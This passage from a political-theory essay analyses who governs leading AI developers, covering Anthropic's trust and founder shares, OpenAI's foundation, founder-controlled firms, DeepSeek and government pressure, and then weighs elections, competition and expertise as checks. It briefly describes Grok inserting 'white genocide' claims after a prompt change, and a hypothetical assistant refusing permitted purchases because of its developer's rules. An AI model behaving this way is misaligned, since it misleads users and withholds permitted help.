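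The four care recipients on the developer's board could gain much more power without anybody gaining or losing a seat. They could receive the evidence behind each rule, put their own proposals to a vote, and hire an adviser with money that the company does not control. Rules that cut people's hours could take effect only after the four or an independent tribunal had approved them. Care recipients would also need to help choose somebody outside the company who could replace its managers on the board. But if the developer created the board and can abolish it by its own decision, they need a law, or a contract that they can enforce, to stop the developer from taking this power back.

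## Who controls the most influential AI systems now?

Unlike the care recipients on the home-care board, who had four of the nine votes, people whose lives are shaped by the leading AI systems have no votes in the companies that build them unless they buy shares, and even then their votes rarely affect the outcome. A small number of founders, trustees, directors and officials make the decisions. Some of these companies limit what their leaders can do, but they mostly rely on other insiders to check that the leaders comply.

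### Dependence without accountability

In *Machine Learning and Power Relations* (2023), the philosopher Jonne Maas notes that people rely on AI systems to reach their goals. A defendant who wants to go home before trial, for example, depends on the court and on the company that built the court's risk-prediction software. Both depend far less on the defendant. Maas argues that this dependence amounts to domination in the republican sense because there are too few ways to hold developers and deployers to account.

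Maas proposes outside audits, and systems whose results people can contest more easily. But an audit protects a defendant only if someone has to act on its findings.

Hamilton makes a similar diagnosis of the algorithms behind advertising and social media. It is more convincing for a baker who finds most of her customers through a social media feed than for the man who hid his search for an engagement ring, who had little at stake. If the company starts to favour video over photographs, she has to learn to film her bread or lose trade, and if it reverses that next year, she has to start again. Her livelihood depends on a ranking she cannot see, set by people who do not have to answer to her.

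### Anthropic after its flotation

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to publish details of its unusual structure before it could sell shares to the public. It priced the shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of the prospectus, describes two special shares that decide who runs the company, neither of which was for sale. The seven co-founders hold one of them through a company they own together. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, but no claim on profits. Holders of ordinary shares divide the other 49.9%, so they would lose to the founders even if they all voted the same way.

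Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains how the founders' share works. Issuing more stock does not dilute it. If no majority of founders agrees, its votes are split in the same proportions as ordinary shareholders' votes. Four of the seven founders can therefore decide a general vote, and two could if only three founders were left. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining.

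Each Anthropic founder has about 240 million ordinary shares, and together the founders own roughly a tenth of the company. They have all pledged to give away 80% of their holdings. If they do, they will own about 2% of the company and still have 50.1% of the general vote.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees, holds the other special share. It elects and can remove most of the directors. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust elects four directors, one of them subject to an extra approval requirement, and the general vote, which the founders control, elects three. The founders therefore share the power to choose the board with trustees who have no financial stake in the company.

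According to Zinner, the existing trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee. Trustees serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, sits on the nominating committee, according to Reuters reporting in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Anthropic can put her there because the trust's power over the board exempts the company from a stock exchange rule requiring such committees to be independent.

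In October 2026, the trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic (2026) describes the trust as a check on how it develops and deploys AI, and emphasises the trustees' expertise and independence. The trustees may well exercise good judgment, but benefit claimants, data workers and rejected job applicants had no part in choosing them and cannot replace them if they don't.

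The trust also has only indirect influence over the decisions that people notice. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. Trustees elect directors, directors oversee executives, and executives and their staff decide how Claude behaves and what it costs. A tenant who thought Claude gave poor housing advice would be several steps removed from the trustees.

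Anthropic employees other than the founders have a separate class of shares that lets them vote on certain limited matters. In September 2026, before the company filed its plans, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that these votes would break ties on some corporate issues. Staff may know more than any outsider about what the company is doing, so even a narrow vote could be useful. But contractors who label data for the company do not get this vote, and staff whose pay depends on the company's success are poor representatives of people harmed by its models.

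Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. But under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty, which leaves other affected people no way to enforce it themselves.

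Enforcing the trust's terms is harder still. In most trusts, the beneficiaries can sue the trustees. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes this one as a "purpose trust", which serves a purpose instead of particular people. Sharma's *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (2026) reports that outside shareholders can enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep that share throughout the lawsuit. At Anthropic's size, such a stake is worth tens of billions of dollars. The trustees, the founders' company and Anthropic itself can also enforce the agreement.

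For a long time, outsiders could not read Anthropic's trust agreement. On 7 October 2026, the pseudonymous blogger loops argued in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) that the public had an interest in knowing who governs increasingly capable models, and asked Anthropic to publish the agreement. Two weeks later, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust's rules as undisclosed. Anthropic filed the agreement on 26 October as part of its flotation. The terms became public when investors needed them, after users had relied on Claude for years.

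### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also puts a body with a public mission above a business. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) describes the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the company, and the foundation's safety committee can veto decisions that affect safety. Formally, the foundation has more power than Anthropic's trust, which elects only a majority of that company's directors.

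The foundation's independence from the company is less clear. The law professor Jesse Fried told Gioino that nearly every director of the foundation also sits on the company's board, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had picked the current board. If Fried is right, the veto mainly gives a group of people power over their own decisions.

The earlier version of this arrangement failed the one time the directors used their strongest power, the power to dismiss the chief executive. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board then reinstated Altman, and the directors most concerned about safety lost their seats. The employees had no formal right to choose the chief executive, but they could force the board to reverse its decision because the company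 was worth little without them.

So the right to remove a leader matters only if whoever uses it can withstand the reaction. Giving affected people seats on an AI company's board may therefore not be enough to give them control. Formal structures can also easily mislead, since a chart of OpenAI's governance in 2023 would have put the directors at the top.

OpenAI has one check that Anthropic's structure lacks. The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated conditions on its restructuring, and Gioino reports that these require the foundation to focus on safety and security. Both attorneys general are elected, so voters in those states have some very indirect control over OpenAI, but this gives no control to a user in Nairobi. Fried suspects that OpenAI would ask the attorneys general to change the terms if those terms made it hard to sell shares.

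### Companies with one or two people in charge

Control is simpler at Meta and at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held a majority of Alphabet's votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg has had voting control of Meta since before it went public in 2012. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which took over his AI company, xAI, in February 2026 and now calls its AI business SpaceXAI. Multiple classes of stock, which can give founders this kind of control, have become more common. Lichtenberg reports that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had them, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

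In republican political theory, it matters that Anthropic's founders have to agree. Zuckerberg or Musk can change his company's direction alone, while at Anthropic four founders would have to agree, and even then they would not control most of the board. That makes sudden or eccentric decisions less likely. But users still have no say in these decisions, and founders who have worked together for years would find it about as easy to agree as three masters who share a slave would.

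Kolodny thinks that only natural persons can be our superiors. On that view, founder control also makes it easier to identify the superior. At Meta the obvious candidate is its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, while it would be hard to find one in a company with thousands of small shareholders and rotating managers.

DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, grew out of a hedge fund that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also started. Liang controls the company, but the Chinese state claims authority over what chatbots may say. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services open to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek's chatbot avoids subjects such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. The state is a strong outside check on the company but not a democratic one, because citizens cannot vote the government out. DeepSeek's users are therefore subject to two powers they cannot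 check, the company and the state.

### The six questions

The table applies the six questions from the standpoint of affected people, so protections for investors or founders against one another do not count. The last column covers US military and security agencies, which use AI systems and also try to influence the companies that make them.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Alphabet, Meta and SpaceXAI | DeepSeek | US military and security agencies |
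|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Information** | Publishes its structure and its principles for Claude | Publishes its main rules for models | Publish who holds the votes, and vary in what they reveal about model rules | Publishes model weights, but little about how it makes decisions | Keep much of their use secret |
| **Agenda** | No right to propose rules | No right to propose rules | No right to propose rules | No right to propose rules | Citizens can lobby Congress |
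| **Weight** | Directors must consider affected people's interests, but need not follow their views | The same duty, plus conditions that attorneys general negotiated | No comparable duty | The state's views count | Indirect for citizens, almost none for foreigners |
| **Removal** | None, since trustees choose trustees | None, since the foundation appoints directors | None, since founders control the votes | None | Citizens can vote out the president and Congress |
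| **Contestation** | Appeals to the company, or a lawsuit | Appeals to the company, or a lawsuit | The same, and Meta's Oversight Board reviews some social media posts | Courts and regulators that answer to the ruling party | Courts and Congress, though secrecy can get in the way |
| **Resources** | No guaranteed support | No guaranteed support | No guaranteed support | No guaranteed support | Little for citizens, almost none for foreigners |

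The companies do best on information, where publishing takes little power away from them, and worst on agenda, removal and resources. Some of them have invited the public to comment on their rules, but they can withdraw that invitation, and it gives the public no right to put anything on a company's agenda.

Lawsuits are the most serious form of contestation in the table, because a court can order a company to pay or to stop. Gioino reports that by June 2026 OpenAI faced several wrongful death suits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to self-harm and violence. But plaintiffs have to show that the company broke the law, so a tenant who simply thinks a rule is bad for tenants has no case.

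Resources might change most easily, because some of the money already exists. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund. They were worth roughly $70 billion at the flotation price. A tiny fraction of that would pay for advisers, translators and organisers for affected people in dozens of countries. The money would count as a resource in the sense of the six questions only if Anthropic could not stop the payments when recipients used them to oppose the company. Otherwise the fund would resemble the Gates Foundation's programme in Botswana, which did much good on terms the recipients did not set.

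### Rules that companies write for their models

The votes matter to most people because they determine who writes the rules that models follow. OpenAI's main rules are called the Model Spec. Anthropic has a constitution, which it uses to train Claude to judge its own answers by written principles.

Abiri's essay *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) gives Anthropic some credit for writing explicit principles, which are easier to examine and criticise than the scattered preferences of people paid to rate a model's answers. But Abiri argues that a list of principles does not explain why a model gave a particular answer. A tenant could read the entire constitution and still not know why Claude left out the strongest legal remedy. Abiri also argues that a company that writes the principles itself cannot give them democratic legitimacy, even if they are excellent.

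The second problem is that Anthropic can rewrite Claude's constitution on its own, which the word "constitution" makes easy to miss. A national constitution limits a government because courts, opposition parties and citizens can hold the government to a text it cannot rewrite alone. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help anybody concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. This instruction is admirable and could make some abuses harder to carry out, but Anthropic also trains the model and could remove the instruction from the next version.

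Unpublished instructions give users even less protection. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and began publishing those instructions. Users noticed the change within hours because it was so crude. A subtler change that made Grok's answers slightly more favourable to one political party might have gone unnoticed for months.

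### The pause that Anthropic withdrew

From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that the world might become more dangerous if one careful developer stopped while others carried on.

That argument may be correct. A company should be able to revise a policy when circumstances change, and a republican has no special reason to think that pausing would have been wise. But the episode shows the difference between making a promise and giving someone else the power to enforce it, which matters for every promise an AI company makes. Pettit's Andrea gave Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard because she knew she might change her mind, while Anthropic kept the power to revise its own promise.

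In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and its organisers cited the withdrawn commitment among their reasons. More than 1,000 people signed within a week. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) describes signers ranging from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. Anthropic was free to ignore them because none of them could put the question before a body with the power to restore the commitment.

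Anthropic could still have changed its commitment under an outside check. If it had needed the consent of an outside body in which affected people had real influence, it could have presented its argument about careless rivals there, and it might have won. People who disagreed would then have had better reason to regard the result as tough luck, because the company would have had to persuade a body that was free to refuse.

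Anthropic's current policy includes something closer to a check, though an internal one. Sharma reports that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision about whether the company has assessed a risk well enough and whether its plans are adequate. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds little to the dangers other developers already create, the board and the trust must both approve the company's risk report, so either can refuse. Sharma asks what happens if they disagree with management, and whether a refusal would hold if the company missed a revenue target.

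Who controls Anthropic's models depends partly on how long the company can afford to delay releasing them. Zinner puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026. A trustee voting on whether to hold back a profitable model would have to consider those bills as well as the danger.

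### The case for insulating a company from investors

Anthropic argues that people who bought shares for profit should not control a technology this dangerous. It does not justify its founders' power by ownership, since they own so little of the company. According to KSL, the prospectus calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and presents the wider structure as a way to put humanity's interests ahead of investors' demands. Once the founders' special share is gone, the board will divide into three groups elected in different years, which makes it harder for a hostile buyer to take over quickly.

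This argument has considerable merit. An investor with a diversified portfolio may never use Claude and may want it to be as profitable as possible. Someone affected by Claude could reasonably prefer control by committed founders to control by a hedge fund. The structure also addresses the worry that foreign governments or criminals might try to buy control of a powerful model.

Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter think that companies have more to fear from mission guardians whom nobody can dismiss. Their main example, as Gioino recounts it, is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. The refusal led to boycotts and lawsuits, and Unilever lost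 billions of dollars in market value. Unilever then gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which was the outcome the board had wanted to prevent.

Fried therefore preferred Anthropic's arrangement as it stood in June 2026, when a large enough majority of investors could end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. He expected this threat to keep trustees from going too far. Both sides of this debate accept that someone should be able to restrain the people in charge, but they disagree about whether it should be trustees or investors. Neither option gives that power to users or rejected job applicants.

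Limiting investors' votes also does not end a company's financial dependence on them. Zinner reports that Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, in shares that have no general vote. Both can still have influence because they supply the company with computing power, and supplier contracts govern when it can draw on finance and what happens if it doesn't pay. Zinner adds that the existence of these contractual rights does not show that anyone has used them to pressure Anthropic. A republican would still count them as power over the company, for the same reason that a kindly master has power over others even if he never uses it.

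Republican political theorists who count any reliable set of rules as a check could reasonably say that Anthropic has gone further than its rivals, because it divides authority between bodies with different interests. Those who side with Pettit would see much less progress. In their view, a slave whose owners set up a committee to supervise one another might be safer, but he would still not be free.

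### What changes when a developer publishes its weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. If a developer keeps them private, everyone else has to use the model through the developer or a company it has approved. If the developer publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can run and alter a copy.

Publishing a model's weights completely removes some of the developer's power over it. After DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, the American search company Perplexity retrained a copy to answer questions on subjects the original avoided. Neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese government could stop it. The charity that built its casework on a developer's assistant would be much better off with its own copy, because nobody could suspend its account or change the assistant overnight.

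A developer that releases a model's weights keeps some power over the model. It chose the training data and decided how well the model would work in each language, and it can decline to publish the next version. A licence may also restrict what people do with the weights. Running a large model is expensive, so a small charity might just end up depending on whoever rents it the computers instead of on the developer.

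Publishing a model helps the organizations that deploy it more than the people they use it on. If a housing office downloads a model to rank repair requests, its tenants cannot tell whether the office has changed how the model ranks their requests. The tenants depend on one fewer company, but the office gains powers that only the developer had before. The important questions for tenants are still whether they can find out about the ranking and appeal against it.

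Publishing a model's weights also limits democratic control, because nobody can recall them. If even a perfectly representative body decided that a model should no longer explain how to make a certain poison, it could change the next version, but thousands of copies already downloaded would keep working as before. Publication spreads power, which reduces the danger of one company dominating everyone but increases the danger from individuals whom no one can check. Which danger is greater probably depends on what the model can do.

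### Governments

Governments use AI systems on people who cannot refuse. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes how Palantir's AI-enabled system Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war on Iran that began in February 2026. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to press reports, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

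Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part Claude had played in the strike, if any. A developer's rules are a weak check if the developer cannot find out how a deployer uses its model. The families in Minab could not influence either organisation beforehand. They had no vote in the United States, no notice that a system was assessing the building, and nowhere to appeal. Nobody could expect an army to consult the people it is about to attack, but rules on targeting, independent investigations and compensation can give weight to the interests of people who have no vote.

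Governments can also exert power over developers. Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. According to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a market analysis, a federal court in California ruled on 27 August 2026 that the designation was unlawful retaliation.

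An elected government has a better claim than a private company to decide how a country defends itself, and few republicans would want armies to need a chief executive's permission. But a government that punishes one company for disagreeing with it is using discriminatory power, much like the state that sent tax inspectors only to hostile newspapers. The court protected Anthropic from that, but it did not decide whether the public wants AI to be used in surveillance or autonomous weapons, a question Congress could settle by law.

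The most recent dispute was almost entirely private. In early December 2026, according to a New York Times report that Digg summarised, the US National Security Agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Both companies had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the codes that protect the internet, and had told the government. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced no pause, but said that the companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to their models. It did not name the affected algorithms.

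A request is not interference if the companies can refuse it safely. Whether they can is hard to judge when the agency belongs to a government that buys their products and had punished one of them earlier in the year for refusing something else. The two companies might comply out of caution, as Tacitus's senators did, even if the agency never threatened them.

The secrecy is easier to defend. Publishing the weaknesses too early could expose everyone's bank accounts and medical records, so the people affected have an interest in not knowing the details yet. Lazar's publicity requirement allows such a delay, but it would still require someone outside the agency and the two companies who knows enough to question them and has the authority to tell them the secrecy has gone on too long. Congressional committees could do this for Americans, but most of the people who rely on those codes live outside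 the United States.

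## Do elections, rival products or experts already solve the problem?

Congress can already question the National Security Agency, anyone who dislikes a chatbot can try another, and AI companies can hire people who know far more about ethics and safety than most voters. If these checks are good enough, nobody needs to invent new ways to represent affected people.

### Himmelreich's objections

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, the philosopher Himmelreich (2022) opposes the call to involve more people in more decisions about AI, from its design to its use, though he has nothing against democracy itself. He thinks democratic states already govern AI, and that extra layers of participation would be ill-founded, redundant and burdensome for the people reformers want to help.

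The charge that the call for democratic control is ill-founded depends on when power needs democratic approval. According to Wielinga and Buijsman, Himmelreich holds that power needs approval if it meets any one of three conditions, which include coercing people and having a pervasive effect on their lives. He argues that AI never has a pervasive effect by itself, because it is always part of an institution that already had the power. For example, when a benefits office uses software to choose whom to investigate, the power to stop someone's payments belongs to the office, which already answers to an elected government.

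Wielinga and Buijsman reply that search engines and social media networks could not exist without their algorithms, so no earlier institution had the same power. Their reply works less well for the benefits office, which could stop payments long before it had any software. But software can change an office in ways that voters cannot easily undo. Bogiatzis-Gibbons describes in *Beyond Individual Accountability* how Kentucky withdrew an error-prone system for detecting welfare fraud, yet social work there remained automated and less skilled. A new government could cancel the contract, but staff would need time to regain the judgment they had lost.

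Himmelreich also thinks participation is the wrong remedy for injustices such as biased hiring software, since a majority might not mind the bias. Lin, in *“Democratizing AI” and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, points out that this argument mostly treats democracy as competitive elections or adding up votes. The argument is strong against a referendum on hiring software, but much weaker against arrangements that give due weight to the groups who suffer from the bias. Wielinga and Buijsman propose such arrangements, although they allow that there may be better ways to remove a particular bias.

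The objection about cost is harder to answer. Himmelreich observes that the most marginalised people lack "the time, the money, the relevant social capital" to take part, so a participatory process will favour everyone else. Paying participants would not help everyone, since Wielinga and Buijsman concede that many people on unemployment benefits cannot work, and may be just as unable to sit on a committee. Mushkani replies that cities already pay for public consultation on physical infrastructure, and that they could adjust their spending on AI systems to the risk. A city should also count what it would cost to repair a harmful system later. These replies justify spending money on a few important decisions, but not asking a claimant with a chronic illness to comment on every program the benefits office buys.

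In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) call eight common sceptical arguments misconceptions, but accept that democratizing AI may have real drawbacks. The burden on people with little time is surely one of them. Himmelreich proposes making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic, which a republican could welcome. If benefits offices had to publish their rules, hear objections and correct mistakes, claimants would need fewer committees. But this helps only with decisions that governments make or control.

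### What the law leaves open

Himmelreich argues that more democratic control of AI would be redundant because voters already control AI through the laws their representatives pass. Wielinga and Buijsman answer that any such law leaves many important choices to somebody else. If a law required AI systems to watermark their output, it would be odd to conclude that voters had decided agencies may replace their translators with AI as long as the translations carry a watermark. Wielinga and Buijsman would accept a law that specifically addressed replacing translators with AI, provided that the legislature had taken the translators' needs into account.

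This answer applies somewhat too broadly, because every law leaves most choices open and few people would want a vote each time an agency changed how it worked. For translators, the ordinary protections of labour law, social security and retraining might be enough. The answer is stronger where a gap in the law gives someone unchecked power over a basic liberty, as it might if a housing office could rank tenants' repair requests by any rule it liked.

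The European Union's AI Act is a good test because elected bodies wrote it specifically for AI. It came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. From 2 December 2026, an amendment bans systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of people without their consent. Developers may not offer a system intended to make such material, or one that will foreseeably make it and lacks reasonable safeguards. No company's directors can vote to lift the ban. Elected legislators imposed it on every developer in the European market without any new form of representation, as Himmelreich would expect.

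The same amendment postponed much of the Act's protection. The duties for high-risk systems cover AI used in fields such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. According to the National Law Review, the amendment delays these duties by sixteen months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Review warns companies against treating the change as a general pause.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made these changes, citing delays in the technical standards that set out how developers can comply, national authorities that were not ready, and a heavier burden on companies than expected. The amendment also weakened a duty to train staff. Companies once had to ensure that employees who work with AI understood it well enough, but now only have to take measures to support that understanding. The regulation cites the experience of "stakeholders" and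 the burden on smaller companies.

The job applicant has some reason to regard the delay as tough luck, since elected legislators approved it and rules that nobody knows how to follow might not protect anyone. The regulation also states that it does not lower the level of protection, but a postponed duty protects nobody until it takes effect. The stated reasons for the delay are mainly about the difficulties of companies and regulators, and CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* similarly describes the original proposal as a way to give businesses more time. The applicant therefore has reason to ask whether anybody spoke for job applicants as forcefully as companies spoke about their paperwork.

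The delay also shows how much of the law is left for experts to write after legislators pass it. Bogiatzis-Gibbons borrows the term "subpolitics" for political choices made within a small professional circle, such as a body that sets technical standards. A committee that decides how much error is acceptable in hiring software is making such a choice, and job applicants cannot vote for its members. Bogiatzis-Gibbons adds that, apart from a narrow list of bans, the Act does not address whether AI should be used in a field at all. A child protection agency may have to show that its software meets the rules, but families have no opportunity to argue that the agency should not use any software to judge them.

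Voters also cannot control what they do not know about. Bogiatzis-Gibbons sets a minimum standard for a state's own use of AI: the use must be public, follow laws that voters can influence, and have a supervisor independent of the executive. Helsinki, Amsterdam, Connecticut and Chile have created or required public registers of the systems their authorities use. But privacy laws in Brazil and the European Union contain exceptions for national security and criminal prosecution, the areas where people have most reason to fear the state.

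### Who may regulate AI in the United States?

Congress has not passed a general AI law, so American states have written their own. The main federal dispute is over preemption, the use of federal law to override state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Five months later the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since then.

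In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a compromise AI bill that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The article also quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Unions and consumer advocates objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

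A single federal standard could be democratic, since Congress represents the whole country. It might also protect people in states that have not acted. But freezing state laws would remove one of the few ways ordinary people have had some influence, and audits of four developers would not replace it. An audit might show that a model is unlikely to help anyone make a weapon, but it would not show whether a tenant's housing office should be using that model.

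San Francisco's Stop Secret Surveillance Ordinance, as Lin recounts, banned facial recognition in policing. It also said that officials should decide whether to buy or use surveillance technology only after seeking "meaningful public input" and giving it significant weight. The ordinance supports Himmelreich, because an existing local legislature asked whether the police should have the technology at all. It also supports Wielinga and Buijsman, because that legislature decided that its own election did not give residents enough say over each new purchase.

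Elections can still change federal policy. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the Democrats' gains in the November 2026 midterms could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but not end the patchwork of state laws. For now, an American's protection from the same hiring software depends heavily on where they live. Foreigners screened by that software could not vote in the midterms.

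### Whose views does policy follow?

Himmelreich's argument depends on elections giving ordinary people real influence over the law. Lin doubts that they do in the United States, citing research by Martin Gilens and by Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson that found policy responds to industry and to people with the highest incomes but not to the working and middle classes. Other political scientists think this exaggerates the gap, because rich and middle-income Americans want the same thing on most issues. Middle-income people therefore often get the policies they want, but they may have had no effect on the result.

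AI companies and their investors have spent heavily to influence the law. More than 450 organisations lobbied on AI in the United States in 2023, up from 158 in 2022, according to federal disclosures. In August 2025, backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured lighter rules. In Europe, the French developer Mistral campaigned against binding rules for general-purpose models during the AI Act negotiations, and the French, German and Italian governments took a similar position in November 2023.

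Lobbying does not always work. The final AI Act put binding duties on the developers of general-purpose models. Many technology companies wanted a ban on state AI laws, but 99 senators rejected it. Some lobbyists represent unions, patients or small businesses, and legislators need to learn about the technology from somebody because, as Lin notes, they often lack the expertise to keep up with it.

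Public opinion has had less visible effect. In the spring of 2025, about four in five American adults told pollsters that the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. By the end of 2026, Congress had still not passed a general law to do this. Lobbying may be part of the reason, but so may party conflict, disagreement about what the rules should say, and the small number of people who vote mainly on AI. The evidence does not show that the industry controls policy, but it does show that elections alone are a weak form of control for a benefit claimant.

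New forms of representation could have the same problem. Mushkani accepts that organised interests can capture participation too, and recommends rotating members, paying them, appointing independent facilitators and publishing the rules for reaching decisions. A small committee that oversees one company's models might be easier to capture than a parliament, because fewer people would be watching it. Doubts about elections are therefore a reason to add other checks, not to move decisions away from elected bodies.

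### Free to use another assistant

Many people would say that a tenant who gets poor advice from one AI assistant should try another. On this view, competition protects users better than a committee could, because a company that treats its customers badly will lose them.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, give the most careful version of the argument. They imagine a personal assistant that refuses to buy meat because its developer's rules forbid it. The refusal imposes the developer's values on a user who sees nothing wrong with eating meat. But they argue that it does not coerce the user if they can easily switch to another assistant or go to the shop themselves. They compare it to a supermarket that sells only vegan food, or a bowling club that does not let men wear skirts, because people who dislike the rules can go elsewhere.

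Now suppose this assistant has become the standard way to shop. Nearby stores take orders only through it, so anyone who wants meat has to drive for two hours. Neither the rule nor the developer's motive has changed, but the refusal now keeps people from doing what they want. Steingrüber and Baum think this could amount to coercion. The coercer would be whoever set the rule, with the assistant only the means, much as an abusive partner can coerce someone by controlling their bank account.

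Steingrüber and Baum liken these background conditions to Kolodny's tempering factors, which also include how easily people can escape a power. A republican can agree that easy exit matters, because a developer has little power over somebody who can leave without losing anything. But once the assistant is the standard way to shop, republicans would object on behalf of vegetarians as well, because vegetarians have no protection against the next rule even if they don't mind this one.

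Competition keeps a developer in check only if customers can tell what they are getting. People notice when an assistant refuses to buy meat, but a tenant who doesn't notice that an assistant left out the strongest legal remedy has no reason to switch. The rivals also have to differ, since five assistants that all refuse to buy meat give a shopper no more choice than one. Steingrüber and Baum worry about AI systems with overly uniform values as well as about monopolies. Bogiatzis-Gibbons points out that training large language models takes so much computing power that it favors a market with a few big companies.

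Access to a product also doesn't give people a say in governing it. Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues, in *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, recall that American parents in the 1950s could buy their children the Gilbert U-238 Atomic Energy Lab, a toy kit containing uranium. However many families bought one, the kit gave them no say in where to build reactors or whether to test bombs. Cheap access to several good chatbots is valuable and may well help a tenant in a dispute with a landlord, but it gives the tenant no say in decisions about the technology that affect everybody.

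Many people affected by AI systems are not the customers. Governments have used algorithms to look for benefit fraud in the Netherlands and to profile job-seekers in Austria. A claimant who objects to such a system can escape it only by giving up the benefit. The customer is the benefits office, which may want software that saves money or flags more people. Companies competing for the contract will try to please the office, so more competition could make the software worse for claimants. A translator who loses work to AI is in a similar position, since switching to a different chatbot will not bring the clients back.

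Competition is therefore a useful check on developers' power over people who choose an assistant for themselves, can see what it does and can leave without much loss. Laws that let people move their data and that break up monopolies would extend this protection to more users. But governments have to pass and enforce those laws, so the argument that competition solves the problem depends on the argument that elections do.

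### Should experts write the rules?

A claimant who has little influence and no way to leave might still be safe if the right people wrote the rules. Steingrüber and Baum call an approach "epistocratic" if experts or theories of ethics determine how an AI system should behave, and "democratic" if the affected people do. They treat the question of who decides as separate from the technical task of making a system follow the rules. For instance, a company can train a model on a written list of principles whether the list came from philosophers or the public.

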